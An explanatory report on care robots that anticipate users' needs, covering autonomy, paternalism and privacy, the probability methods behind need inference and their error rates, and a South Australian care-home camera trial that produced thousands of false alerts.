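# Autonomy, surveillance and paternalism in care robots that anticipate needs

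## What is a care robot that anticipates needs, and what is at stake for its user?

A care robot is a physical machine that helps a person with daily living, health routines or company, partly or wholly on its own. Many care robots act only when instructed or on a timetable. Some provide anticipatory assistance, which means they use readings from cameras, motion detectors or door sensors to estimate what the person needs and start helping before anyone asks. The users of this assistance are mostly older or disabled people, many of them with dementia. Researchers develop it largely because paid carers are scarce and family carers are overstretched. A robot can anticipate needs only by monitoring the person, and the help it offers may not be what the person wants.

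*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article from the end of May 2026, describes one such robot in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. The couple could not find enough home care workers, so she wrote to a robotics professor at the nearby University of New Hampshire (UNH) to ask about robotic dogs. They got a Stretch 4 instead, a wheeled machine with a telescoping arm, which they call Robbie. Several times a day it rolls out of the hallway and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise now, yes or no. If he says yes, its screen shows a workout video. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

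Robbie anticipates less than a visitor might think. It follows a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall and consists of exercise instructions, reminders for meals, medicine and the evening routine, and short wash-up prompts. O'Brien mentions a sensor trigger only for the wash-up prompts, which start once Brian has entered the bathroom, so the rest presumably run by the clock. If so, the nudge to drink is based on the time of day, not on an estimate of how much he has drunk.

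UNH's *Research Spotlight* (2025) explains that the UNH team bought the robot and programmed it. Momotaz Begum, the computer scientist who leads the technical work, told Sanborn (2025), in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*, that it was still a research prototype that graduate students maintained. By September 2026, UNH (2026) was reporting that the system runs on its own and needs no daily maintenance. Nobody at the university appears to steer Robbie through its day. The project's reminders to drink are automatic, but when a robot brought someone a drink at a UNH demonstration in April 2026, the photograph that ran with O'Brien's story showed an engineer operating it.

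### Kinds of system, and what sets them off

Care robots are usually sorted by the help they give. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots in caring* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 248 publications, separates physically assistive robots, which fetch, carry and lift, from socially assistive robots, which help through talk, prompting and company. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) adds ambient sensing systems, which are not strictly robots but use cameras, microphones, radar and pressure mats to monitor a home in the background. To help anyone, these systems need a way to respond to what they detect, which may be a robot that drives up to the person or just a voice from a speaker.

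A single machine can fall under all of these headings. Stretch has an arm and a gripper, but in Durham it mostly talks and shows videos, using information from sensors around the home. In pilots run by its maker, Hello Robot, people with severe mobility impairments drive a Stretch from a phone app to fetch water, close the blinds or feed themselves. What triggers a robot's actions is therefore a much better guide than its type to whether it anticipates needs.

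A care robot can act on a person's command, as in the phone-app pilots, on a timetable someone set beforehand, or on an inference that software draws about the person from sensor data. UNH's project uses timetables and inferences, but mostly not commands. Sajay Arthanat, the occupational therapist who leads it with Begum, told Sanborn that some care routines start at a set time and others start when the person does something or goes somewhere in the home. In some cases, he said, the AI recognises a pattern and begins to help by itself.

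*Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026) reports on two households that had the robot for at least three months. The project's clearest example of inference is a routine described on the accompanying poster. When a person stands at the microwave for a fixed number of seconds, the software treats the delay as a sign of confusion, and the robot drives over and plays a video on how to use the appliance. However, the person may just be waiting for their food to heat.

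Robbie's bathroom prompt is a borderline case of inference. The sensor detects that Brian is in the bathroom, and the rule attached to it makes only a small guess, that he has not yet washed and would want to. Another UNH household had a reminder to go for a walk whenever the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit, which responds to the weather and involves no conclusion about the person. The distinction matters because a system always needs data about the user before it can infer anything, while it can follow a timetable without watching them, at the risk of prompting at the wrong moment.

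### How much anticipation exists in 2026

The most widespread product is ElliQ, a tabletop companion from Intuition Robotics. The University of Texas Medical Branch, which is recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with one for about eight weeks, reports that ElliQ is already in thousands of American homes (UTMB, 2026). This socially assistive robot chats, gives reminders for medicines and appointments, and suggests wellness activities. It also starts conversations without waiting for a command and learns about its user over time. That is a step towards anticipation, although a robot can take the initiative, for example by reminding someone of a two o'clock appointment, without estimating what they need.

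Much of the research still relies on scheduled activities. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a robot in nine people's homes for a week to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, a programme of mental activities for people with dementia. The participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, and relatives often had to help start them. Stretch 4, a robot for physical tasks, costs $29,950, and Hello Robot markets it to researchers and developers, not to families.

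The remaining systems infer a need and act on it. In 2019 Washington State University had a prototype, the Robot Activity Support System, that used smart-home sensors to work out where residents were, what they were doing and when they needed help. According to WSU, the robot then found the person, played video instructions, or led the way to a snack or to their medication. Seven years later such systems remain experimental. UNH's pilot covered five families for about six months each, and the team tailored the software to every household. One family needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. Begum told Sanborn that general-purpose AI was not yet ready for robots that serve people directly, and that every new participant brought new technical problems. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for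 Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) comes from an earlier stage of development, in which researchers ask the people concerned what a robot that detects disorientation should do.

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) illustrates full anticipation with a fictional user, Joshua, a 60-year-old veteran with Alzheimer's disease. His assistant whispers reminders through an earpiece, suggests a walk when he seems down, tells his children whether he has taken his medicine (at his own request), and uses daily data from thousands of other patients to foresee problems. The robots that UNH, UTMB and Hello Robot describe do far less. AI has advanced very quickly since 2019, but in June Begum told HealthTech's *The Path Forward to Advancing Care for Dementia Patients* (2026) that unstructured homes are still the greatest challenge for robots that work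 unaided, and that one failure in perception or decision-making could endanger a vulnerable patient.

However, a motion sensor and a timer by the microwave are enough to raise the ethical questions, even without Joshua's assistant.

### Autonomy, paternalism, capacity and privacy

Autonomy is a person's authority over their own life. Roboticists use the same word for a machine's ability to work unaided, which is better called robot independence, since a robot can become more independent while its user loses authority. Autonomy involves both making decisions and carrying them out, and it helps to distinguish the two. A woman who cannot lift a glass can still decide when to drink. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, decides what his Stretch 4 robot should do, and the robot does it. He says in Hello Robot's announcement that the controls make the robot feel like "an extension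 of my body".

Brian Marquis's situation is harder to classify. He is able to wash, but "I can't remember to wash my face and my armpits," he told O'Brien, adding that the robot had almost set him free. When he wants to be clean, the robot's prompt helps him carry out his own decision, but on a day when he would rather not wash, the same prompt pressures him to decide otherwise. Supporters of relational autonomy, the view that people become and remain self-governing through relationships and support, would say that needing the prompt does not reduce his autonomy.

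Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. Most people accept soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are uninformed, involuntary or not competent. For example, a daughter might take a carton of milk from her father because he has not noticed that it is sour. Hard paternalism, which is more disputed, overrides choices that are informed, voluntary and competent. If the father knows his doctor's advice about salt and still prefers his soup salty, his daughter is being a hard paternalist when she hides the salt.

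Which of the two applies often depends on decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Because capacity varies with the decision and the time, a diagnosis cannot establish whether someone has it. A man with dementia may be unable to judge whether to sell his house but able to judge whether he wants lunch, and he may be able to make a choice in the morning that he cannot make in the evening. The law has its own tests for capacity.

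Privacy also has several parts. One is control over information, such as who learns that you got up four times last night. Another is control over spaces, such as being able to shut the bathroom door and be alone. The third, which people forget more easily, is control over one's own decisions, free from comment and supervision. A participant in the UNH pilot at first liked the idea of a daily reminder to put on suitable shoes before a walk, but later found it intrusive. Nobody had leaked any data about him, but he disliked having a machine supervise his choice of shoes. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher who studies the project's ethics, told Sanborn that the reminder had begun to affect the participant's sense of independence, because he already knew how to do this.

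### One inference, four problems

In their review, Leineweber and colleagues list eleven broad hazards for people who receive care from social robots, from stigma to deception about relationships. Four problems are especially relevant to robots that anticipate needs. Consent is difficult because the person must agree to help in advance, but its form depends on what the software later infers. Privacy is at risk because the system has to observe someone to infer anything, and other people may see the results. The person may also refuse help that the software rates as necessary. Finally, dependency is a concern because help that always comes before they act may weaken their habit of noticing and acting for themselves. The review's main headings for care recipients cover informed decisions, privacy and dependency in some form, but refusal has no heading of its own.

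Suppose that at three in the afternoon a home system concludes that a man has not drunk since morning. No sensor has measured his drinking, so the software infers this from the lack of movement near the kettle and the fridge door staying closed. He may have drunk from the bathroom tap. When UNH announced the project's funding, it described the same logic for medicines. If a sensor near the pill bottle detects no movement, the system infers a missed dose.

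To get this far, the system must have monitored his kitchen all day, and it now holds a record of what he did there. His daughter and his nurse might both like to see that record. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that clinicians may want detailed data where residents want firm limits on what a system records and shares. It is unclear whether he agreed to any of this. Perhaps he agreed to "reminders" in March, expecting a voice at mealtimes, and nobody mentioned that the reminders would depend on a running count of his drinks or that his family might see the count.

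Suppose the robot suggests a glass of water and its user says no. He may have forgotten that he has had nothing to drink since breakfast, in which case a second reminder is soft paternalism at most, and he would probably be grateful for it. Or he may have a long bus journey at four and not want to need a toilet on the way, in which case pressing him is hard paternalism. The sensor readings are identical in the two cases because the sensors record his behaviour but not his reasons.

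The robot's designers therefore decide for him in advance what it does after he says "no". In UNH's original plan for missed medicines, the robot repeats its spoken reminder and, if a few attempts bring no response, alerts a human caregiver elsewhere, a step known as escalation. In its September 2026 description, UNH says the robot "ensures" that people comply with its prompts. That is a stronger word than Robbie's yes-or-no question to Brian Marquis would suggest, and it matters a great deal which of the two describes an ordinary day.

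A robot's prompts could make its user less dependent or more so. They can keep a forgetful man drinking enough to stay in his own home, and they can relieve the person who would otherwise have to watch him. Brenda Marquis now leaves Brian with Robbie while she buys groceries. But a man who used to pour himself a glass of water at noon may stop once a robot reliably comes at three, and his family might not find out until it breaks down.

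## How does a robot infer what someone needs, and how often is it wrong?

Before a system reminds a man to drink some water, it goes through several steps. Sensors record events or their absence, such as a fridge door that stayed shut. Software uses the readings to infer what he has or hasn't been doing, compares this with his usual routine and estimates what he needs. The system then chooses whether to act, ask or wait. Each step uses the previous result without checking it, so errors accumulate. If four steps were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about two times in three.

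### From sensor readings to a routine

Home sensors measure simple physical things. A door contact registers whether a door is open, a motion detector registers a warm body moving, and an accelerometer worn at the waist registers sudden changes in speed. Some systems respond to a particular change in the scene. For instance, the robot in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026) starts to help, without being asked, once a person has finished moving an object.

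The next step, activity recognition, labels a stretch of readings as an activity such as "breakfast". Developers usually choose the list of labels in advance and train the software on examples. If someone does something that isn't on the list, the software tends to label it as the listed activity it most resembles.

Software can then learn the order in which a person usually does things. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) does this mostly by counting. Suppose a woman got up, washed and had breakfast on 50 mornings, and on 40 of them she took her medicine next. The model then puts the probability of medicine after that sequence at 0.8. If today's sequence is new, the model falls back on shorter ones, such as what she usually does after breakfast alone. It predicts the next object she will use in the same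 way, so that a robot could bring it. When its confidence in an object is below 0.5, it passes up to five candidates to a language model, GPT-4.1, which picks one.

After 65 days of training data, this model scored 0.80 for activities and 0.65 for objects on the F1 scale, which combines misses and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. The language model alone, without the person's history, scored 0.57 for activities and 0.00 for objects. Adding it to the counting model raised the average score only from 0.72 to 0.73. Data on a person's own routine apparently helps far more than general knowledge of how people spend their mornings. However, the households were simulated and the software had the location of every object at all times, so prediction is likely to be harder in real homes.

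A personal history also helps because the same cue can mean different things in different people. One man who rubs his knees may want a heat pad, while another may be about to stand up. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), the robot builds up a memory of one user over several days, including how that person has acted and what help they have had. But the robot has little history to use in its first days with someone.

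### Estimating a goal with Bayes' rule

Many methods for estimating what a person is trying to do rest on Bayes' rule, which in this setting reads:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given what they have just done. It is proportional to (∝) how likely the behaviour would be if they had that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. The software calculates this product for every goal on its list and scales the results to add up to one. The rule works equally well for a need or a state of mind, such as confusion.

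UNH's microwave prompt treats a long pause as a sign of confusion. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a man is confused on 10% of his visits to the microwave. He pauses long enough to trigger the prompt on 90% of those visits, but also on 60% of ordinary visits, because he is waiting for soup to heat. He is therefore confused and triggers the prompt on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all visits, and triggers it while waiting for soup on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. When the prompt goes off, the probability that he is confused is 9 / 63, or one in seven. It is this low because ordinary visits are nine times as common as confused ones.

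A better sensor would help more here than a better model. Suppose a smart plug detects whether the microwave is running, and that during these pauses the microwave is off on 80% of visits when the man is confused but only 5% of ordinary visits. If he is standing in front of a microwave that is off, the probability that he is confused rises to about 73%.

To fill in P(behaviour | goal), the software usually assumes that people act roughly in line with their goals. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) gives the standard mathematical version, in which the user is "approximately optimizing" a cost, such as the distance still to cover, and the probability of a movement falls exponentially as its cost rises. If one way of reaching for a cup has a cost two units higher than another, it is about seven times less likely. The software therefore infers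 that someone probably wants the cup if they move straight towards it, and probably doesn't if they move away. The longer 2017 version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, describes this model as the basis of many successful systems.

The assumption is usually reasonable when someone reaches for a cup. It is weaker when people dawdle, change their minds or take a detour. The method also assumes that the person's true goal is on its list of possible goals. If someone wants something the designers didn't anticipate, the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to one, so the software can assign a very high probability to a goal the person does not have.

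### Shared autonomy in arms and wheelchairs

Researchers have developed these ideas most fully for shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and software helps. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), people with severe motor impairments may control a robot arm with a two-axis joystick, a sip-and-puff switch, head tilts, an eye tracker or brain signals. These inputs are noisy and offer far fewer independent commands than an arm needs to reach, turn its hand and grasp. The software therefore uses the start of a movement to estimate which object the person wants, then supplies part of the remaining movement.

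The simplest way to combine the two is to blend them:

motion = (1 − c) × user's command + c × robot's command

The software's confidence in its estimate, c, ranges from 0 to 1. The user has full control when c is 0, and the robot has full control when c is 1. In the version that Javdani and colleagues tested, confidence depended only on the distance between the robot's hand and the nearest object. If help begins at 40 centimetres, c is 0.75 at 10 centimetres, and the robot contributes three quarters of the motion. If the hand passes close to a cup on its way to something else, the user therefore gets a lot of help they may not want.

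Javdani and colleagues' method weights every possible goal by its probability and picks the motion that works best on average across all of them. If a cup and a canteen both stand straight ahead, the arm can move forward before the software has identified which one the user wants. The software updates the probabilities from the user's inputs alone. If it also counted the robot's own movements as evidence, any drift towards the cup would keep raising the probability that the user wanted the cup.

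In their experiment, ten people used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a joystick-controlled arm. With the new method they finished significantly faster and with less effort, but they felt less in control. One participant who admitted to being faster wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own". On a scale from 1 (prefer the simple blend) to 7 (prefer the new method), the average was 2.9, but this lean towards the blend was not statistically significant. All ten also had experience in robotics, so they may not represent people who depend on such an arm every day. Still, the results suggest that speed alone is a poor measure of help.

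One problem is that users cannot see what the software has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes how this causes trouble whether the inference is right or wrong. When it is right, users keep steering because they do not know that the robot could finish the job. When it is wrong, they notice only once the arm is well off course, and then have to work hard to bring it back. The paper proposes that the robot exaggerate the direction of its movement early on, so that a user who wants a glass can see at once that the arm is heading for the tissues instead.

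Powered wheelchairs divide control in the same way. Some combine the joystick signal with sonar readings to avoid obstacles, and one experimental design stops the chair when brain signals suggest that the user is frustrated. Leaman and La (2017) write in *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs* that people who cannot plan or follow a route benefit most from a chair that drives itself, but only if they spend most of their time in the same controlled surroundings. For people who can plan a route, they add, a chair that only prevents collisions may be better.

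In many of these systems, the same program estimates the user's goal and decides how to help. *GUIDER* (2026) argues for giving these tasks to separate parts of the software. Among other things, this would make it easier to find out whether a robot did something unwelcome because it misread the person or because it read them correctly but intervened too readily.

### Vision and language models that decide when to step in

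A robot that watches someone in the kitchen has to decide whether there is anything to do, without the constant stream of evidence that a user provides by steering a robot arm. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly given this decision to models that process video and language. Some systems leave the final step to the person, as in *ProVox* (2025), where the robot works out a helpful action, shows and speaks its plan, and waits for the user to confirm it. Others let the model decide when to speak or move.

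*ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) tested this ability on 5,383 videos of 75 tasks, in which annotators had marked the moments that called for a response. GPT-4o missed 59% of those moments and stepped in at 39% of the moments that called for nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 9% but stepped in wrongly 77% of the time. The researchers' own system, trained on this kind of material, missed 13% and stepped in wrongly 35% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now well behind the best models, so these figures are better evidence of the trade-off between missing needs and stepping in wrongly than of what current models can do.

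The same trade-off shows up in newer systems. In November 2026, Feng, Wang and colleagues tested five services that process live sound and video (*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*). Most scenes came from robots' work in shops, restaurants and reception areas. The right response was a warning in some scenes, such as when a child was climbing a shelf behind a caregiver's back, and silence in others, where people were just reading or chatting.

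| System | Test | Stepped in when it should have stayed out | Missed a moment that called for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zhu and colleagues | 39% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zhu and colleagues | 77% | 9% |
| ProAct-Helper | Zhu and colleagues | 35% | 13% |
| GPT Realtime | Feng and colleagues | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen Omni | Feng and colleagues | 50% | 69% |
| MOSS | Feng and colleagues | 42% | 80% |
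| Gemini Live | Feng and colleagues | 24% | 83% |
| Doubao | Feng and colleagues | 22% | 76% |

The two tests use different scenes and scoring, so only rows from the same test are comparable. For the five live services, the last column covers risks that called for a warning. Four of the five spoke up more often in harmless scenes than in risky ones, and Doubao spoke up only two percentage points more often in risky scenes. When one of these services speaks up, that is therefore little or no evidence of danger.

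Specialised training helps with timing. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built ProAgent, which pairs two models. The small one, trained on more than 20,000 videos, has the only job of deciding several times a second whether to respond. The larger one works out what to say or do. When the researchers told ProAgent what to look out for, its F1 score for timing was 42%, against 36% for the best rival. When they gave it only a general role, its score was 33%. The general role is closer to a care robot's job, since nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in a home.

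ProAgent also made 0.18 unwarranted responses a minute in the general role, or about eleven an hour, compared with about 50 to 90 an hour for the general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 60 trials with Reachy Mini, a small robot, ProAgent also beat GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 and Claude Fable 5. In the 20 trials that involved responding to people's needs, it completed 85% of what the situation required, compared with 68% for GPT-6 Astra, 64% for Gemini 3 and 19% for Claude Fable 5. Speed probably explains some of this gap. In the video tests, the three companies' models took around 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, while ProAgent took about one second, so a model could recognise the need correctly and still respond too late.

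Yang and colleagues point out that a timely response to a recorded video does not show that anybody benefits, and that "permission to act remains distinct from an inferred need". Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot's intentions need not match the person's, because people's own plans may be poor, and their system prioritises useful steps that the person is not currently working on. That principle is sensible when a robot fetches a new bin bag while someone ties up the old one, but it would be much more contentious for a robot that looks after someone.

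### Act, ask or wait

Once the software has a probability that help is wanted, it needs a rule for what to do with it. Suppose that right help is worth 10 points, wrong help costs 20, asking costs 2 because it interrupts, and waiting is worth 0. These numbers are an illustration and come from no real product. Let p be the probability that the person wants help, and assume that the robot hears the answer correctly and does what the person says. The expected values are:

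- act: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- ask: 10p − 2
- wait: 0

Asking is better than waiting when 10p − 2 > 0, or p > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 30p − 20 > 10p − 2, or p > 0.9. The robot should therefore wait when p is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 90%, and act without asking only when it is above 90%.

Asking is better than waiting when p, the probability that the person wants the help, is greater than the burden of asking divided by the benefit of wanted help. Acting without asking is better than asking when 1 − p is less than the burden of asking divided by the harm of unwanted help. The benefit of wanted help doesn't affect the second threshold because a person who wants the help gets it either way, so the robot only has to weigh the interruption against the risk of an unwanted act.

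These thresholds depend on the penalties the designer sets as much as on anything about the user. If the software estimates a 0.7 probability that a woman wants her cardigan, the robot asks her under the penalties above. If the designer lowers the penalty for an unwanted cardigan to 5 points, the threshold for acting drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and the robot brings it without asking, even though the woman and the sensor readings are the same.

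A designer who wants to spare users constant questions might raise the penalty for asking from 2 to 7. The robot then never asks. It waits until p reaches about 0.67 and then acts. Another designer, worried about missed needs, might set a penalty of 90 for waiting when the person wanted help. The robot then asks whenever p is above 0.02, which would be reasonable for chest pain but unbearable for deciding whether someone wants a cardigan, so a single set of penalties for a whole household is almost certainly wrong.

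The calculation also depends on p being accurate. If the software reports 0.95 in situations where people want help only 70% of the time, the robot acts without asking, and its expected score is 1 point instead of the 5 it would get by asking. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting trigger thresholds to match the real error rates and getting human confirmation before any intervention with serious consequences.

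Users may not want a robot to ask before everything it does, even if that seems the safest default. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how people would interact with a wall that changes shape on request. Participants wanted to feel in control but also expected the wall to pick up on things they had never said. The 20 people in the study's design workshops were aged 24 to 34 and trained in design or architecture, so older or disabled people may well feel differently about how much a machine should guess.

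### Why most alarms can be false

Emergencies pose a problem because they are rare. In a hypothetical care home with 50 residents, a system checks each resident for a fall once an hour, and there is one fall every five days. The system detects 95% of falls (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 98% of the checks where nobody has fallen (its specificity). Both figures would look respectable to a buyer.

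The system makes 50 × 24 = 1,200 checks a day. In nearly all of them the person has not fallen, but 2% of these checks set off an alarm, which makes about 24 false alarms a day. On average, there are 0.2 real falls a day, and the system detects 0.19 a day. So 0.19 / 24.19, or about 0.8%, of alarms are real. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, a 2018 review, calls this share the precision. Staff would answer about 126 false alarms for every real one.

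Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the specificity would have to be about 99.98%. The system could also require a second sensor to detect the fall before raising an alarm. If that sensor had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every two days and precision would rise to 27%, though the system would miss slightly more falls. But errors are rarely independent. For example, dropping heavily into an armchair may register as a fall on both the camera and the accelerometer.

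Real fall detectors also raise frequent false alarms. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a 2020 study that used recordings of real falls, found that a specificity of 95.5% meant more than five false alarms an hour, because the software makes so many judgements. The best method in the study detected over 80% of falls but still raised a false alarm every two hours, which the researchers considered too often for practical use. False alerts were also a serious problem in a camera trial in South Australian care homes.

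Laboratory figures can also overstate sensitivity. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012) tested established detection methods on real falls. The methods detected 57% of the falls on average, and their results were considerably worse than in earlier laboratory tests. Those methods are old now, but the reason for the gap probably still applies: volunteers who fall onto a mat on purpose do not fall the way frail people do when they lose their balance.

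More common events are much easier to detect. In a 2017 hospital study, *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device*, a bed alarm went off 119 times over 328 days of use, and 81 of the alarms (68%) were real. Patients get out of bed far more often than they fall, so a designer can sometimes detect a frequent event that comes before the rare one. However, *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review from October 2025, concluded that current evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries.

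### Why errors fall unevenly

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017), a detector raised ten false alarms in 214 hours with nine care-home residents, and detected the one fall that occurred. Two residents accounted for most of the false alarms, while three had none. The detector raised no false alarms in almost 29 hours with five young adults, but that could easily be luck, since at the residents' rate only one or two would be expected in that time.

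Such differences are likely because each step of the inference assumes something about how people behave. In shared autonomy, the software treats the user's inputs as evidence of a goal, but a tremor or spasm can move the joystick without any goal behind it. Developers can set the model to expect noisier input, but it then needs more evidence before it helps. The people who most need early help with a movement may therefore get it later than others, or be helped towards the wrong object.

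Routine models assume instead that the future will resemble the past. The model by Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub gives rare sequences little weight so that a one-off disturbance does not spoil its predictions, but a new routine is also rare at first. When a man comes home from hospital with a walking frame and different pills, the software has two months of data on how he used to live. The study simulated disturbances from tidying, pets and toddlers, and the changes in routine after a stroke would be a much harder test.

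Dementia undermines several of the assumptions a robot uses to infer what someone needs. The 14 carers and practitioners interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* described disorientation as coming and going, sometimes within short intervals. They recognised it from repeated questions, phone calls, wakefulness at night, or someone waiting for a meal at the wrong time. One relative spoke of a family member "thinking it's like five years earlier". Someone in that state may be acting sensibly towards a goal from another time, such as getting ready for work, which is unlikely to be on the software's list of possible goals.

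The interviewees also said that established routines help people with dementia stay oriented, and that confusion grows when those routines break down. A system that detects trouble by comparing today with a normal day may therefore give useful warnings early in the dementia, but later, when the person needs the most help, there may be no normal day left to compare with.

Published error rates for people with cognitive impairment are scarce, and they vary with the task. *Stakeholder Insights* cites a study that detected disorientation from an older person's usual GPS tracks about 95% of the time, with false positives below 3%. This method works for people who go out and follow regular routes. Another study used wearable accelerometers to detect spatial disorientation in people with cognitive impairment and reached an AUC of 0.75. Given one disoriented moment and one oriented moment, the software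 would pick out the disoriented one three times out of four, compared with half the time by guessing.

The large video tests are of little help here because Zhu and colleagues took most of their material from collections of skilled activities, instructional videos and surveillance footage of crimes. Such models can also be fragile. On one of these collections, a version of their system had an F1 score of 76% for identifying the task when it saw the scene from the best camera angle, but only 11% from other angles. In a real flat, the camera has to go where there is a shelf and a socket, which may not give it the best angle.

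The clearest measurements are of speech recognition. In *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) had a small robot called Misty lead a session of memory activities with three dementia professionals and five people with mild to moderate dementia. Each session called for 27 spoken responses. Speech recognition failed on 4%, 15% and 37% of the professionals' responses. The paper reports results for four of the people with dementia, and recognition failed on 44%, 52%, 59% and 100% of their responses. They often spoke quietly, mumbled or paused to find a word, and the software treated the pauses as the end of a response. The man with the 100% failure rate kept trying to answer while the robot carried on talking.

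The sample is tiny and covers a single speech service, and newer services may do better. But failures to understand speech matter beyond conversation, because asking is supposed to protect against wrong inferences. If, with the earlier illustrative values, the robot fails to understand half of a person's answers and treats each failure as a no, asking is worth only 5p − 2. The robot should then stay silent until p reaches 0.4, instead of 0.2, and act without asking from 0.72, instead of 0.9. A designer who only maximises expected value will therefore build a robot that asks this person less often, and acts on weaker evidence without asking, than it would with someone who speaks clearly.

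## What has happened when such systems were used in homes and care homes?

Most systems that people have lived with run on timetables, so there is little evidence about anticipatory assistance outside the laboratory. One well-documented test of software that automatically determines when to call for help went badly in two South Australian care homes.

### Cameras that called the staff

The trial came about after a resident's daughter hid a camera in an Adelaide nursing home in 2015 and caught a carer abusing her parent, according to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022). SA Health, the state health department, ran the trial from March 2021 to March 2022 at two of its sites, a residential aged care service in Mount Pleasant and Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service. It hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to evaluate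 the results.

The system had cameras and microphones in common areas and bedrooms, and software to detect falls, screams, calls for help and a fourth category called "assist", originally named "violence". InDaily reports that the original name made staff uncomfortable because, with so many false alarms, it implied that they were abusing residents. When the software detected an event, it texted an off-site monitoring centre, where an operator phoned the care home. Alalouff, who covered the evaluation for the security trade press, notes that the operators did not view footage, so they could not rule out false alarms before phoning. The system also saved the 90 seconds before each event and the five minutes after it, and kept the recordings for seven years.

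The bedroom devices ran only with consent. According to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians agreed. Because that figure includes residents whose guardians decided for them, the number who wanted a camera in their own bedroom could be well below 41.

Over the year the system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as real events. That is about 33 a day across the two sites, where SA Health and the homes had expected ten, according to PwC's evaluation, as quoted in iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. A large share occurred because nurses often drop to one knee to help a resident, and the software classified this as a fall. In October 2021 the pilot introduced a separate "sit-fall" alert, but false alerts then rose sharply because the new category also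 matched the nurses' kneeling position. Many alarms therefore went off when a carer was already beside the resident.

The system also missed most real events. It detected fewer than 2% of them between July and December 2021, and 22% in the last three months of the trial. Crikey (2022) reported that it detected real falls and calls for help accurately, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when real events are rare, but this detector was also poor. It was more likely to detect residents who moved around their rooms a lot or were often loud, so it was presumably less likely to detect someone who fell and lay quietly on the floor.

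Staff had to deal with every phone call. At an illustrative three minutes each, checking the false alerts would take 600 hours in total. Staff paused the alerts 18 times, and 70% of them said the trial had not improved their ability to respond to safety events. In the final months they could no longer answer every alert, and at least one they missed was for a resident's real fall.

The government budgeted A$785,000 for the trial and spent A$839,564, according to its reply to a parliamentary question (South Australian Hansard, *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*). That is about A$14,700 per resident. Frank Pangallo, who asked the question and had campaigned for cameras in care homes, complained in a speech that the original plan was to cover at least five homes for A$500,000 (South Australian Hansard, 2022). After the evaluation, the cameras stayed in place but were switched off.

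PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia* (2022) suggests, based on the trial, that video surveillance may disrupt care. This reading has some support from staff, who reported that false alerts took time away from residents and from giving out medicines, but it does not rest on any measured change in residents' health. The residents were mostly untroubled. iTnews reports that some found the extra attention comforting, since a false alarm meant that somebody came to see them.

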